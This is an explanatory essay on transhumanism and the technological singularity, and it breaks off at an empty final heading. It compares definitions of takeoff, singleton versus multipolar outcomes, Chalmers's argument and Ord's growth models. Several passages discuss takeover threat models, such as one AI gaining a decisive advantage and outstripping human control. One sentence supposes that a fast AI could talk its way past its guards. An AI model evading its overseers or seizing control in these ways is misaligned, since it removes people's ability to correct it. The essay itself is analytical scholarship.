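# Technological transformation: one decisive point, or gradual change through many actors

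## The separate questions behind "one point or many actors"

Transhumanism is the view that humans may and should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits. Many transhumanists also expect a singularity, a supposed point after which machine intelligence transforms the world faster than humans can follow. Other writers expect gradual change through many firms, states and communities, or think change should happen that way regardless of forecasts. This disagreement involves at least five separate disputes, though people usually present it as one with two sides. A writer can take the "one point" side in some of them and the "many actors" side in the rest.

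### The basic terms

The biologist Julian Huxley coined the word "transhumanism" in 1957, according to Farman's *Transhumanism* (2022). Huxley hoped that the human species would transcend itself as a whole, and his essay was more about spiritual development than machines. The later movement grew up around cryonics (freezing bodies in the hope of reviving them) and took shape in California in the 1980s. It has never been uniform. Some transhumanists care mostly about improving human bodies, others about computer minds that would eventually succeed us. A free-market, anti-government strain dominates in Silicon Valley, while the sociologist James Hughes defends a regulated, democratic one. Farman describes the movement as counting on technology to accelerate inevitably and exponentially, but someone could want a longer life and a better memory without believing that forecast.

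Recursive self-improvement means AI systems helping to design better AI systems, which then contribute more. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. The paper describes it as a chain in which each AI creates the next. The definition covers both a system that edits its own files and one that builds an entirely new system.

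*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how the loop would work in practice. Each generation of AI would take over more of the research, in effect giving the laboratory a larger and faster workforce that builds the next generation sooner. The paper cites figures from the AI company Anthropic, where AI did 1% of research and development work on its own in March 2026 and 26% by August, with people supervising only in broad terms. These are the company's own measurements, and heavy use of AI in research does not yet amount to a self-sustaining loop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which the gains of one cycle have to add to the capacity for the next. It also notes that recursive improvement does not imply one AI rewriting itself, since the cycle can run through many AI agents, human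 researchers, automated tests and computing infrastructure.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, instead defines it as AI going from a small source of influence in the world to an overwhelming one. AI could meet the first definition without meeting the second, because a very capable system has little influence if nobody uses it.

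Diffusion is the spread of a technology into use across firms, institutions and countries, as distinct from its invention. AI companies use their newest research systems internally first, as Chan and colleagues note, so diffusion already starts later than invention. Diffusion also has degrees. A firm that rents an AI model by the hour can use it without being able to build one, while a firm that buys the underlying algorithms, or gets them through a leak, may soon be able to build its own.

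### Five questions

1. How abrupt is the change?
2. Does one project drive it, or do many?
3. Does it leave one dominant power or several?
4. Who may rightly steer it?
5. Do values converge or stay various?

Abruptness, drivers and dominance are questions about what will happen, while steering is a question about what should happen. People ask about values in both senses, often without saying which they mean.

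Abruptness has caused a good deal of confusion, though it sounds like the simplest of the five. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures takeoff by the time it takes to get from roughly human-level AI to AI vastly beyond the combined intellect of humanity: minutes to days is fast, months or years is moderate, and decades or centuries is slow. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defines it by economic growth instead. On his definition, which *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* sets beside Bostrom's, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. A doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, roughly six times the more familiar rate of 3%, at which doubling takes more than twenty years. So a "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense includes years of roughly 19% growth before growth reaches 100% a year.

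Christiano's test identifies smooth change, which can still be very fast. The post *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster* suggests that a smooth takeoff might even arrive sooner, because developers would be using AI for AI research throughout. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but very steep. In the model discussed there, by the researcher Tom Davidson, about three years pass between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them, and significantly superhuman systems follow within another year. In *The Six Epochs* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil similarly writes that growth rates will stay finite, with no mathematical break, but that the result will still look like a rupture in history to people without enhancement.

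How many actors drive a transformation is a separate question from how fast it happens. The long argument between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and the economist Robin Hanson illustrates the difference. Yudkowsky described a single AI that quickly outstrips the world's ability to control it. He proposed recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, though he later suggested that such a takeoff did not strictly need it. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes Hanson's own account of the scenario he doubts, in which one AI system and a small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale, then find one big innovation in software architecture. Hanson objects to the unevenness of this scenario, as he does not expect one project to pull away from all the others.

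Summaries of Hanson often turn this into a claim about pace. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* presents his view as one of gradual change, like the Industrial Revolution, in which many inventors build on one another's work. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* cautions against reading that as slow, since Hanson has also argued that machine intelligence could shorten the economy's doubling time to months. The two descriptions are compatible if the inventions accumulate over a long time and the growth they eventually make possible is very fast. There are also intermediate answers to the question of what drives the change. Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written on AI as a set of services, treats self-improvement as a continuum that runs from the whole world working to improve a system to a single system improving itself with almost no outside help.

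Dominance concerns who holds power afterwards, regardless of who invented the technology. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, while in a multipolar world several independent actors keep enough power that none can dictate to the rest. *Paths to singleton* shows how the same steady technical progress could lead to either a singleton or a multipolar world. If AI projects sell each advance as soon as they make it, anyone with capital can keep up, but if they hoard their advances, the leading project may at some point use all its AI to improve itself and get permanently ahead.

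Predicting who will control a technology does not settle who has the right to control it. Even if everyone agreed that a particular company would build the most powerful system, they could still disagree about whether the right to decide what the system is for belongs to the company, its government, voters, or everyone the system affects. Facts do limit the plausible answers, since there is little point in giving a parliament authority over a technology if nothing it does can change how the technology develops. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) keeps prediction separate from evaluation. He thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, and he says that one could be good, bad or neutral.

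With values, it is easy to confuse a forecast with a judgement about what ought to happen. The forecast is about whether contact, competition or greater intelligence will lead people and machines to want the same things. Whether variety is worth protecting, and how much we should give up to protect it, is a separate question, so someone can expect convergence and deplore it. Farman's criticism of transhumanism is partly about what ought to happen. He finds its picture of the future narrow because it defines intelligence and life around the forms that one civilisation happens to prize. Plurality, the programme of the economist E. Glen Weyl and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, also starts from the value of difference, and its aim is technology that helps different groups cooperate without becoming alike.

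### Two invented cases

Even careful writers conflate these questions. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) introduces the debate as a choice between a breakthrough within a small group and a continuous, distributed acceleration, which ties abruptness to the number of actors. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* gives discontinuity and decisive advantage separate columns in a table, but then explains a discontinuity as one project suddenly having much better AI than everyone else combined. On that wording, a sudden jump that everyone makes at once would not count as a discontinuity.

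Technological change could be about as abrupt as anyone has feared and still leave power spread among many actors. Suppose that one spring a university group publishes a cheap training method, complete with code, and a hundred firms in thirty countries already own the computers needed to use it. By the end of June, each firm is running systems that outdo its best human researchers, and every chart of AI ability shows a sudden jump. But no firm leads by more than a few days, and none can dictate to the others.

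Suppose that AI improves a little every year for ninety years. Thousands of laboratories contribute, the economy never grows by more than 4% in a year, and no single advance seems revolutionary. One trading federation gains slightly more from each improvement than its neighbours do. It lends them money, then runs their power grids, then their courts, and they join it one by one because staying out puts them at a greater disadvantage each decade. In the ninetieth year a single chancellor governs everybody, even though the change was gradual and many actors contributed to it.

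Scenarios similar to the second case appear in the literature. Bostrom describes how support for a world authority might grow gradually as problems that only it could solve become more pressing, and he points to the long historical movement from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states. One row of *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios*, for the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, combines a decisive advantage for one project with no discontinuity, although according to a note beside his name he has several scenarios in mind.

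Neither story determines what happens to values. The hundred firms might chase the same customers until those customers all want the same things, and the chancellor might let every province keep its own laws and religion. Bostrom allows that a singleton could contain as much variety as a liberal democracy. He would also count it as a singleton if all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values, even without a ruler. Whether the hundred firms or the chancellor do the steering, one can ask what entitles them to decide.

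Invented cases can only show that a combination of answers is possible. The answers may still be correlated. For example, if takeoff lasts days, an actor slightly ahead in time could be far more capable than its rivals, who would have little chance to copy anything. Much of the serious disagreement is about how strong such links are, which is an empirical question.

### Where the main writers stand

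| Writer | Position in one line | Questions it mainly answers |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Growth follows a smooth curve to a single destination, the merger of humans and machines. | Abruptness, values |
| Yudkowsky | One AI quickly outstrips the world's ability to control it. | Abruptness, drivers, dominance |
| Hanson | Growth may become extremely fast, but no single project runs away from the rest. | Drivers |
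| Christiano | Weaker AI transforms the world before the strongest systems exist, so growth accelerates in stages. | Abruptness |
| Bostrom | A single highest authority is more likely than not in the end, by a sudden or a gradual route. | Dominance |
| Weyl and Tang | Technology should help different groups cooperate without becoming alike. | Steering, values |

Yudkowsky and Hanson directly disagree about whether one project can get far ahead of the rest of the world. Many of the other pairs mostly address different questions. Kurzweil's smooth curve is compatible with both Hanson's many projects and Bostrom's single authority. His single destination is a claim about what people will become. It doesn't imply that merged humans would agree about anything, though it leaves less room for a community that would rather not merge. Christiano's forecast could come true or fail without refuting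 Weyl and Tang, who are proposing what technology should be for.

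## What transhumanist writers mean by the singularity

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function stops being well behaved, for instance by going to infinity. Transhumanists have used it for at least three claims about the future, and someone could accept any one of them while rejecting the others. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge used it to mean a limit on prediction, since people cannot foresee what minds far better than their own will do. Kurzweil uses it for a date on a long curve of accelerating technology. Many philosophers now use it for I. J. Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines.

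### A limit on prediction

The term "singularity" predates Vinge. The mathematician Stan Ulam recalled John von Neumann saying in the 1950s that ever faster technological progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge (1993) quotes the remark in *The Coming Technological Singularity* but thinks von Neumann meant ordinary progress. For Vinge, the singularity requires minds greater than ours. Without them, he expected only a glut of technical riches that society would never properly absorb.

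Animals adapt mostly at the pace of natural selection, whereas humans can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge expected superhuman minds to outpace us by a similar margin and to create still more intelligent minds on ever shorter timescales. He argued that we would then have to discard our models of the future. The mathematician Klainerman (2026) recounts in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Vinge had already used the image of a black hole for this in a 1983 essay.

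Vinge separates "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a better kind of mind. He gives the example of a dog's mind, which would probably never reach a human insight even if it ran at high speed for the equivalent of a thousand years. The limit on prediction depends on strong superhumanity, because we can say a fair amount about a mind that is merely fast. For example, it could probably talk its way past guards who thought a million times more slowly.

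Hanson objected that a creature with human-level understanding could grasp higher levels at least in outline, even if slowly. Vinge admitted he had no decisive answer and came to find Hanson's view increasingly plausible, though his intuition still favoured the strong claim. The objection has some force, because physical limits and competition for scarce resources might constrain even very alien minds, and a forecaster could reason from those constraints without understanding the minds.

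Vinge based his dates mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013) reprinted the essay with notes from 2003, in which he still considered that range reasonable. The thirty years ended in 2023 without the general superhuman intelligence he had described, though about four years remain in the 2005–2030 range.

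Vinge named four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than any person. A large network, together with its users, might wake up as an intelligent entity. The links between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect. Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification", and thought it very likely an easier path than pure AI, because humans already come with the hardest problems solved.

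He suggested projects such as chess tournaments open to teams of humans and computers, and software that would let a group of colleagues work as a kind of combined organism. He thought the internet was progressing fastest and might bring about the singularity before anything else did. So the singularity, as described in the essay that made the idea famous, did not have to come from a single machine, and on three of the essay's four routes humans would be part of the superhuman intelligence.

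But spreading the intelligence over many people would not settle who holds power. A network that becomes a single intelligent entity might also act as one, even if it includes millions of people. One of Vinge's early readers pointed out that amplifying individuals could create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge had hoped to find clearly safer approaches to the singularity, but concluded only that these might give people more options.

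### Accelerating change

Kurzweil's singularity is a stage in a very long process. His law of accelerating returns holds that each generation of technology supplies the tools for making the next, so progress compounds. Success also attracts more money and talent, which raises the rate of compounding. In 2001 he calculated that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which includes *The Six Epochs*, he predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024).

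Neither date has arrived. It will soon be possible to check the 2029 forecast, if people can agree on what counts as human level. The 2045 date is harder to test because the curve is smooth and has no special point in that year. Kurzweil chose it because he expected new machine intelligence that year to be a billion times all the human intelligence of 2005. People also remain part of the process in the merger that *The Singularity* (Kurzweil, 2001) describes, while Good imagined machines far surpassing human intelligence.

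In a 2003 discussion with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec, Kurzweil favored a model of doubly exponential growth because he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. In this model, the growth rate itself rises exponentially, but the curve never reaches infinity at a finite date. The philosopher Toby Ord cites the discussion in a footnote to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field expects a literal infinity.

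Extending curves is risky even when they stay finite. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives the example of world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A famous 1960 model predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Kurzweil usually answers this kind of objection by saying that computing has moved to a new technology whenever the old one reached its limits, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. He is right about the past, but this does not guarantee that a successor will always be ready in time.

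### An intelligence explosion

Vinge quotes Good's argument, which starts by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to control it. No one built such a machine by the end of the twentieth century, although Good had thought it more probable than not that someone would.

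By Good's definition, the machine is a better designer than any human, so it can presumably produce at least one machine better than itself. An explosion also requires that improvements keep coming, without each one being much smaller or much slower to find than the last, and Good's premises don't guarantee that. He also compares the machine with any individual person, while designing a modern AI system takes a large organisation. A machine that outperforms each engineer individually might not outperform all of them working together, although copies of the machine could presumably form a team.

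Yudkowsky's later version specifies a speed. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) quotes his 2008 premise that, after "criticality", self-improvement reaches superintelligence "on a timescale of weeks or less". "Criticality" comes from nuclear physics, where a chain reaction sustains itself once each fission triggers, on average, at least one more. AI would reach the analogous threshold when each improvement leads to at least one further improvement of similar size. The premise sets no date for criticality, so the passing of years alone cannot refute it. Several years of gradual progress with heavy help from AI would count against it only if AI had already crossed the threshold during that time.

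### Chalmers's argument

In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers turned this reasoning into a formal argument. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits the basic idea to Good. His version runs:

1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

"AI" here means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. "Before long" means within centuries, while "soon after" means within decades or years. Every line also includes the proviso "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to design other systems, such as a war, a successful ban or a lack of motivation.

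The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject a premise or expect a defeater. A ban is one possible defeater, but Vinge thought bans would fail because the economic and military advantages of automation are so large that a country which forbids an advance only leaves it to somebody else. If diminishing returns make better systems too hard to design, the capacity to build them is missing, which makes one of the "if" premises false and does not count as a defeater.

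Chalmers defends premise 1 by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence without any understanding, and by arguing that we could in principle emulate the brain, since it is a physical system. Thorstad grants this premise for the sake of argument. Other philosophers doubt that "general intelligence" is a coherent quantity, or that computers could ever have much of it. The best reply is that Chalmers can restate his argument for any capacity that helps a system design its successors. Klainerman objects that hunger, pain and desire shape human thought, and that cameras and mechanical limbs don't give a machine those experiences. Even if that is true, a machine might become very good at designing machines without them.

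Premise 2 requires only a short step. Chalmers expects engineers to reach AI by an "extendible" method, one they can keep improving, so the same method should soon take them a little further. (Ordinary reproduction also creates human-level intelligence, but parents cannot improve the method in this way.) Max More, a philosopher who helped found the modern transhumanist movement, disagreed. He thought human-level AI fairly plausible but superintelligence much more remote. Thorstad, however, allows that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". AI+ seems likely to follow AI unless the limit of machine intelligence lies right at the human level, which would be a strange coincidence.

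Most of the dispute is about premise 3, which covers the large jump from AI+ to AI++. Chalmers relies on what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. The outcome depends heavily on this thesis. If each system can build a successor 10% more capable than itself, 73 generations give a thousandfold increase. But if each percentage gain is nine-tenths as large as the one before (10%, 9%, 8.1% and so on), the total never exceeds about 2.7 times the starting level, however many generations follow.

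Chalmers supports the thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average human. He regards the difference between them as relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designs nothing of importance. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the early days of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing computers, and that it isn't clear Turing's machines could design anything.

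Anthropic's figures suggest that AI systems now do a measurable share of AI research, so the remark about Turing's machines matters less. Thorstad's objection to relying on one early observation still applies, because even a good record over the past few years would not show that returns will hold up over dozens more generations.

### Thorstad's doubts about runaway growth

Thorstad also gives five reasons to doubt the broader claim that machine intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude beyond ours. The simplest is that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. Even steady exponential growth is often far too slow for an explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold.

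A defender can answer that long periods of accelerating growth have happened before. Ord cites the economist Michael Kremer, who found that the growth rates of population and the economy rose over the last million years, roughly in proportion to the number of people alive. That makes acceleration less extraordinary than Thorstad suggests. But population growth also shows that such an acceleration can stop, and no one can predict when from arguments about the burden of proof.

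A more substantial worry is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad reports that in the 1950s a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) produced over forty drugs that American regulators approved, and by the 2000s fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling every two years or so only because companies put vastly more people and money into the work. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI cannot remove this difficulty, because it lies in the problems themselves, no matter who tries to solve them.

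This is probably his strongest point, but it doesn't show that growth must slow down. Research productivity means output for a fixed amount of research effort, and in recursive self-improvement the effort grows along with the output, because a more efficient AI lets the same computers run more AI researchers. Ord shows that in a standard economic model this extra labour may or may not outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas, depending on the size of each effect. The chip industry's record fits either outcome, since extra effort kept the doublings going for over forty years, but human researchers could not have kept increasing that effort forever.

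Bottlenecks may also limit how much AI can speed up technological progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. For AI, the slow tenth might be building a factory, mining materials or generating power. This limit applies to a fixed process, but a cleverer designer might find another process that avoids the slow step. Even a tenfold speed-up would be dramatic, since it would turn a decade of research into a year.

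Physical limits cannot be avoided in this way. Thorstad notes that the best transistors are only about ten times the diameter of a typical atom, and that chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them. Nobody seriously denies that there is a ceiling, but premise 3 depends on how high it is. The human brain runs on roughly twenty watts, which suggests that today's chips are far less efficient than physics allows. AI++ may still be out of reach, because a self-improving system might hit one of several lower ceilings that Ord lists, including the limits of neural networks as a design and a shortage of suitable training data.

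Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites a survey in which exponential increases in computing brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. The best chips held 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent. Vinge had a similar worry. In the notes to *Technological Singularity*, he calls software complexity the strongest argument against a singularity and half-jokingly proposes a law that software's effectiveness grows only with the logarithm of hardware power.

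Ord has a good answer, at least for chess and Go. Researchers measure strength in these games by Elo ratings, a logarithmic scale on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten. A straight line in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds. Whether progress looks linear or exponential depends on the scale, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence. This weakens Thorstad's evidence, but it also raises a difficulty for Chalmers, because "10% more intelligent" has no definite meaning until someone chooses a scale.

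Thorstad shows that Chalmers has not established premise 3, but he doesn't refute it. His objections mostly depend on how quickly returns diminish, which is an empirical question. He also attacks the idea of faster-than-exponential growth, which Chalmers may not need. By Thorstad's own calculation, a quantity that doubles every two years grows a thousandfold in twenty years. Twenty years is well within Chalmers's "soon after", so exponential growth might be enough to produce AI++ in time. Thorstad would still ask why the doublings should continue for so long.

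### One moment or one actor?

Chalmers's premises do not specify how many actors there are. "There will be AI++" is true whether one laboratory builds it or a hundred do. Each step may also take decades, so the premises do not imply a decisive moment. That conclusion requires a further claim about speed, such as Yudkowsky's "weeks or less". The conclusion that a single project will dominate requires the claim that the gains stay inside that project, which Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about.

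Good's phrase "the first ultraintelligent machine" comes closest to giving one machine a special role, but being first matters much less if a rival's machine is ready a week later. Vinge's notes in *Technological Singularity* contrast a "hard takeoff" lasting a few hundred hours with a "soft takeoff" lasting decades or more than a century, which he thought would leave far more room for planning and experiment. The worst case he imagined was a hard takeoff in an arms race between two states, with decades of espionage compressed into the race's last few hours.

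### How people use the word now

Public figures have begun to describe the singularity as under way. Klainerman quotes Elon Musk, who said in February 2025 that we are "on the event horizon of the singularity". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, went further in June 2025, saying "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started."

Altman's sentence mixes several meanings of "singularity." An event horizon is the boundary of a black hole, past which nothing can return, so the phrase recalls Vinge's image. "Takeoff" is a term associated with the intelligence explosion. But *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman's essay, describes a change that would feel gradual to the people living through it, which is closer to Kurzweil's smooth curve.

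For Klainerman, AI reaches the event horizon when it can improve itself without human help, and he doubts that it has. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, improved only within a framework that people had designed. The Darwin Gödel Machine goes further. It repeatedly rewrites its own coding software and tests the results, and some of its changes can make it better at changing itself. AlphaEvolve works on algorithms, including some that engineers use to train its underlying language model. Klainerman accepts that such systems improve parts of their own machinery, but he sees nothing close to a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence.

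Klainerman and Altman may disagree less about the facts than about what "takeoff" means. Altman's claim was defensible in June 2025 if a takeoff starts when AI begins to speed up AI research, but premature if it starts only when the process can continue without people. They do seem to differ over what comes next. Klainerman expects that, for the foreseeable future, humans will make the major improvements that need new ideas or fundamental changes in design. People can check that forecast by finding out whether humans or AI came up with the ideas behind each new generation of AI.

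## When self-improvement would produce a decisive point in time

Chalmers's argument depends on whether each gain in machine intelligence makes the next gain easier or harder to achieve. Economists and AI researchers have turned that question into equations, which define a decisive point exactly, as a date at which AI capability goes to infinity. Growth that has such a date is called singular. All singular growth is faster than exponential, but not all faster-than-exponential growth is singular, though a common way of writing the equations makes the two look the same.

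### The standard equation

Let A be some measure of what AI systems can do. The standard model of recursive self-improvement is

dA/dt = kA^r

The left side is the speed at which A rises. The constant k sets the general pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly the current level of A affects that speed.

If r is 0, A rises by the same amount every year. If r is between 0 and 1, the yearly gains get bigger, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If r is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the last by a constant factor, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. The table shows how many years A takes to climb from a starting value of 1 when k is 0.1.

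| r | To reach 2 | To reach 4 | To reach 8 | To reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 | 20 | 36.6 | Never |
| 1 | 6.9 | 13.9 | 20.8 | Never |
| 2 | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |

For r = 2, the solution is A = 1/(1 − 0.1t). The first doubling takes 5 years, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25, and the infinite series of doubling times adds up to 10 years.

A model like this can be useful even if A never reaches infinity, as Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. A grows a hundredfold in the first 9.9 years, while the exponential in the middle row less than triples. If real progress followed the model's curve for that long and departed from it only in the last five weeks before the predicted infinity, the model would still have predicted most of what mattered.

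### Where the exponent comes from

The usual derivation starts from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here L is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each one. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only about 52%, because some of them pursue the same idea or get in one another's way. β measures how fast ideas become harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A cuts the percentage growth rate by about 29%. With a fixed number of researchers, any β above zero makes growth slower than exponential. Jones explained that technology had grown exponentially because the population, and with it the supply of researchers, had also grown exponentially.

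AI could supply researchers much faster than population growth does. Suppose AI systems can do research as well as people, and let A be their efficiency, meaning the amount of work they do per unit of computing power. A laboratory with a stock C of computing power then has L = CA researchers, so doubling the efficiency doubles the workforce on the same chips. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

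If the number of chips stays fixed, this is the standard equation with r = 1 + λ − β. So r is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, meaning the extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty slows it down.

With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is 1.1. Each doubling takes about 7% less time than the one before, and if the first takes a year, A reaches infinity after about fifteen years. If β is 0.65 instead, r is 0.95, each doubling takes 3.5% longer than the one before, and there is no singularity. Nobody can measure the difficulty of finding ideas anywhere near precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

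Ord points out that this is not strictly a model of an intelligence explosion, because A measures efficiency. The laboratory gets more and more copies of a researcher who never becomes more intelligent. He suggests treating the result as a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also try to make their successors more intelligent.

### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the standard equation, growth is either singular or at most exponential, with nothing in between. Ord shows that this is a side effect of writing the speed of progress as a power of A, and he replaces kA^r with an arbitrary function f(A). At level A, a small gain takes time equal to the gain divided by f(A), so the time needed to climb from the starting level to infinity is the integral of 1/f(A). A singularity exists if that integral is finite, provided f(A) stays above zero all the way up. Ord calls this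 the blow-up condition. For r = 2, the integral of 1/(0.1A²) from 1 to infinity is 10, which matches the table.

Now suppose the speed of progress is proportional to A log A. This rises faster than A, so A eventually outgrows every exponential. But the time taken to reach a given level is proportional to the integral of 1/(A log A), which is log log A. This increases without limit, although extremely slowly, so A never becomes infinite in a finite time. Starting from A = 2, with the same constant of 0.1, A is about 6.6 after ten years, 168 after twenty and 1.1 million after thirty. This is the doubly exponential growth that Kurzweil favoured.

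Such growth could happen if AI researchers learn a little from one another. The factor A would come from their number, and the factor log A from each one becoming slightly more productive as the community grows. But Ord admits that the gap between exponential and singular growth is narrow in such equations. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1 restores the singularity, and a little duplicated effort would slow growth to exponential or below. He would regard the possibility as a footnote if improvement really were continuous.

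### Improvement in rounds

A laboratory has to design, train and test a system before that system can help with the next one. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker from thirty metres away. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Ord calls the time for one full round of the loop the generation time, which in AI research may be months or years.

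The case with r = 2 changes completely if the generation time is fixed. Suppose each round takes a year and adds 0.1A², where A is the value at the start of the round.

| Year | A, with continuous improvement | A, with yearly rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 10 | Infinite | 6.1 |
| 15 | – | About 16,000 |
| 16 | – | About 26 million |

The singularity disappears because only a finite number of rounds have taken place by any given year, and each added a finite amount. This is true even if rounds last a month or a minute, and however strongly the gains grow from one round to the next. Shorter rounds would keep A closer to the continuous curve for longer. A still grows very fast, by a factor of about 1,600 in year 16 alone.

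Ord then lets the generation time vary and proves a theorem. A reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two things are true:

1. The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to infinity.

If the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds are over by any given date, so A is still finite. If the gains have a finite total, A can never rise by more than that total. If the lengths have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many rounds finish by a definite date, and A passes every finite level by then.

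The first condition is hard to meet. Rounds that last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink towards zero, but their total length still grows without limit, so they don't meet it. Rounds that last 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on do, because they add up to exactly one year. The second condition is much weaker. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on are enough, because their total grows without limit.

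Ord illustrates this with two processes. In the first, the nth round lasts 1/n and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A has more than six hundred digits after four rounds, but there is no singularity. In the second, the nth round lasts 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n to A. A gains less than 8 in the first thousand rounds, yet it reaches infinity after about a hundred times the length of the first round. Anyone would rather live through the early part of the second process, which suggests that whether a process has a singularity is a poor guide to how dangerous an explosion would be.

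Ray Solomonoff, a computer scientist, gave an example in 1985 that meets both conditions. Suppose computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those computers take over the research that makes them faster. After the first doubling, these systems work twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and computer speed would become infinite after four years. But real chip-making faces the rising costs and physical limits that Thorstad describes, and factories need time to produce a new type of chip, however quickly someone designs it.

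### The course Ord expects

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. An AI agent can already rewrite the software around its own model within seconds, but the gains will probably run out soon if the model itself stays the same. Better pretraining (the long first stage of training) takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines could take decades.

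If the generation time has a floor and each round multiplies A by a constant factor, the explosion goes through several phases. At first, human researchers produce exponential growth. As AI takes over the work, rounds get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once rounds reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, A approaches a ceiling and levels off. A model of singular growth might fit the second phase very well and then fail. Ord's phases contain no single decisive date, but the period when rounds are getting shorter might be brief enough to feel like one.

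Luuk explores a similar lower limit in a computer simulation, where an artificial researcher looks for improvements by testing one hypothesis at a time. Higher intelligence makes the researcher more likely to choose a productive hypothesis but does not shorten the test. A researcher that always made the best available choice finished in 9.4 units of time when each test took 1 unit, and in 902 units when each test took 100. It ran about nine tests in both cases, and more intelligence could not have reduced that number. But the simulation assumes a fixed test time. A real laboratory could run several tests at once, and in software many tests are already fast.

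### What measurements can show

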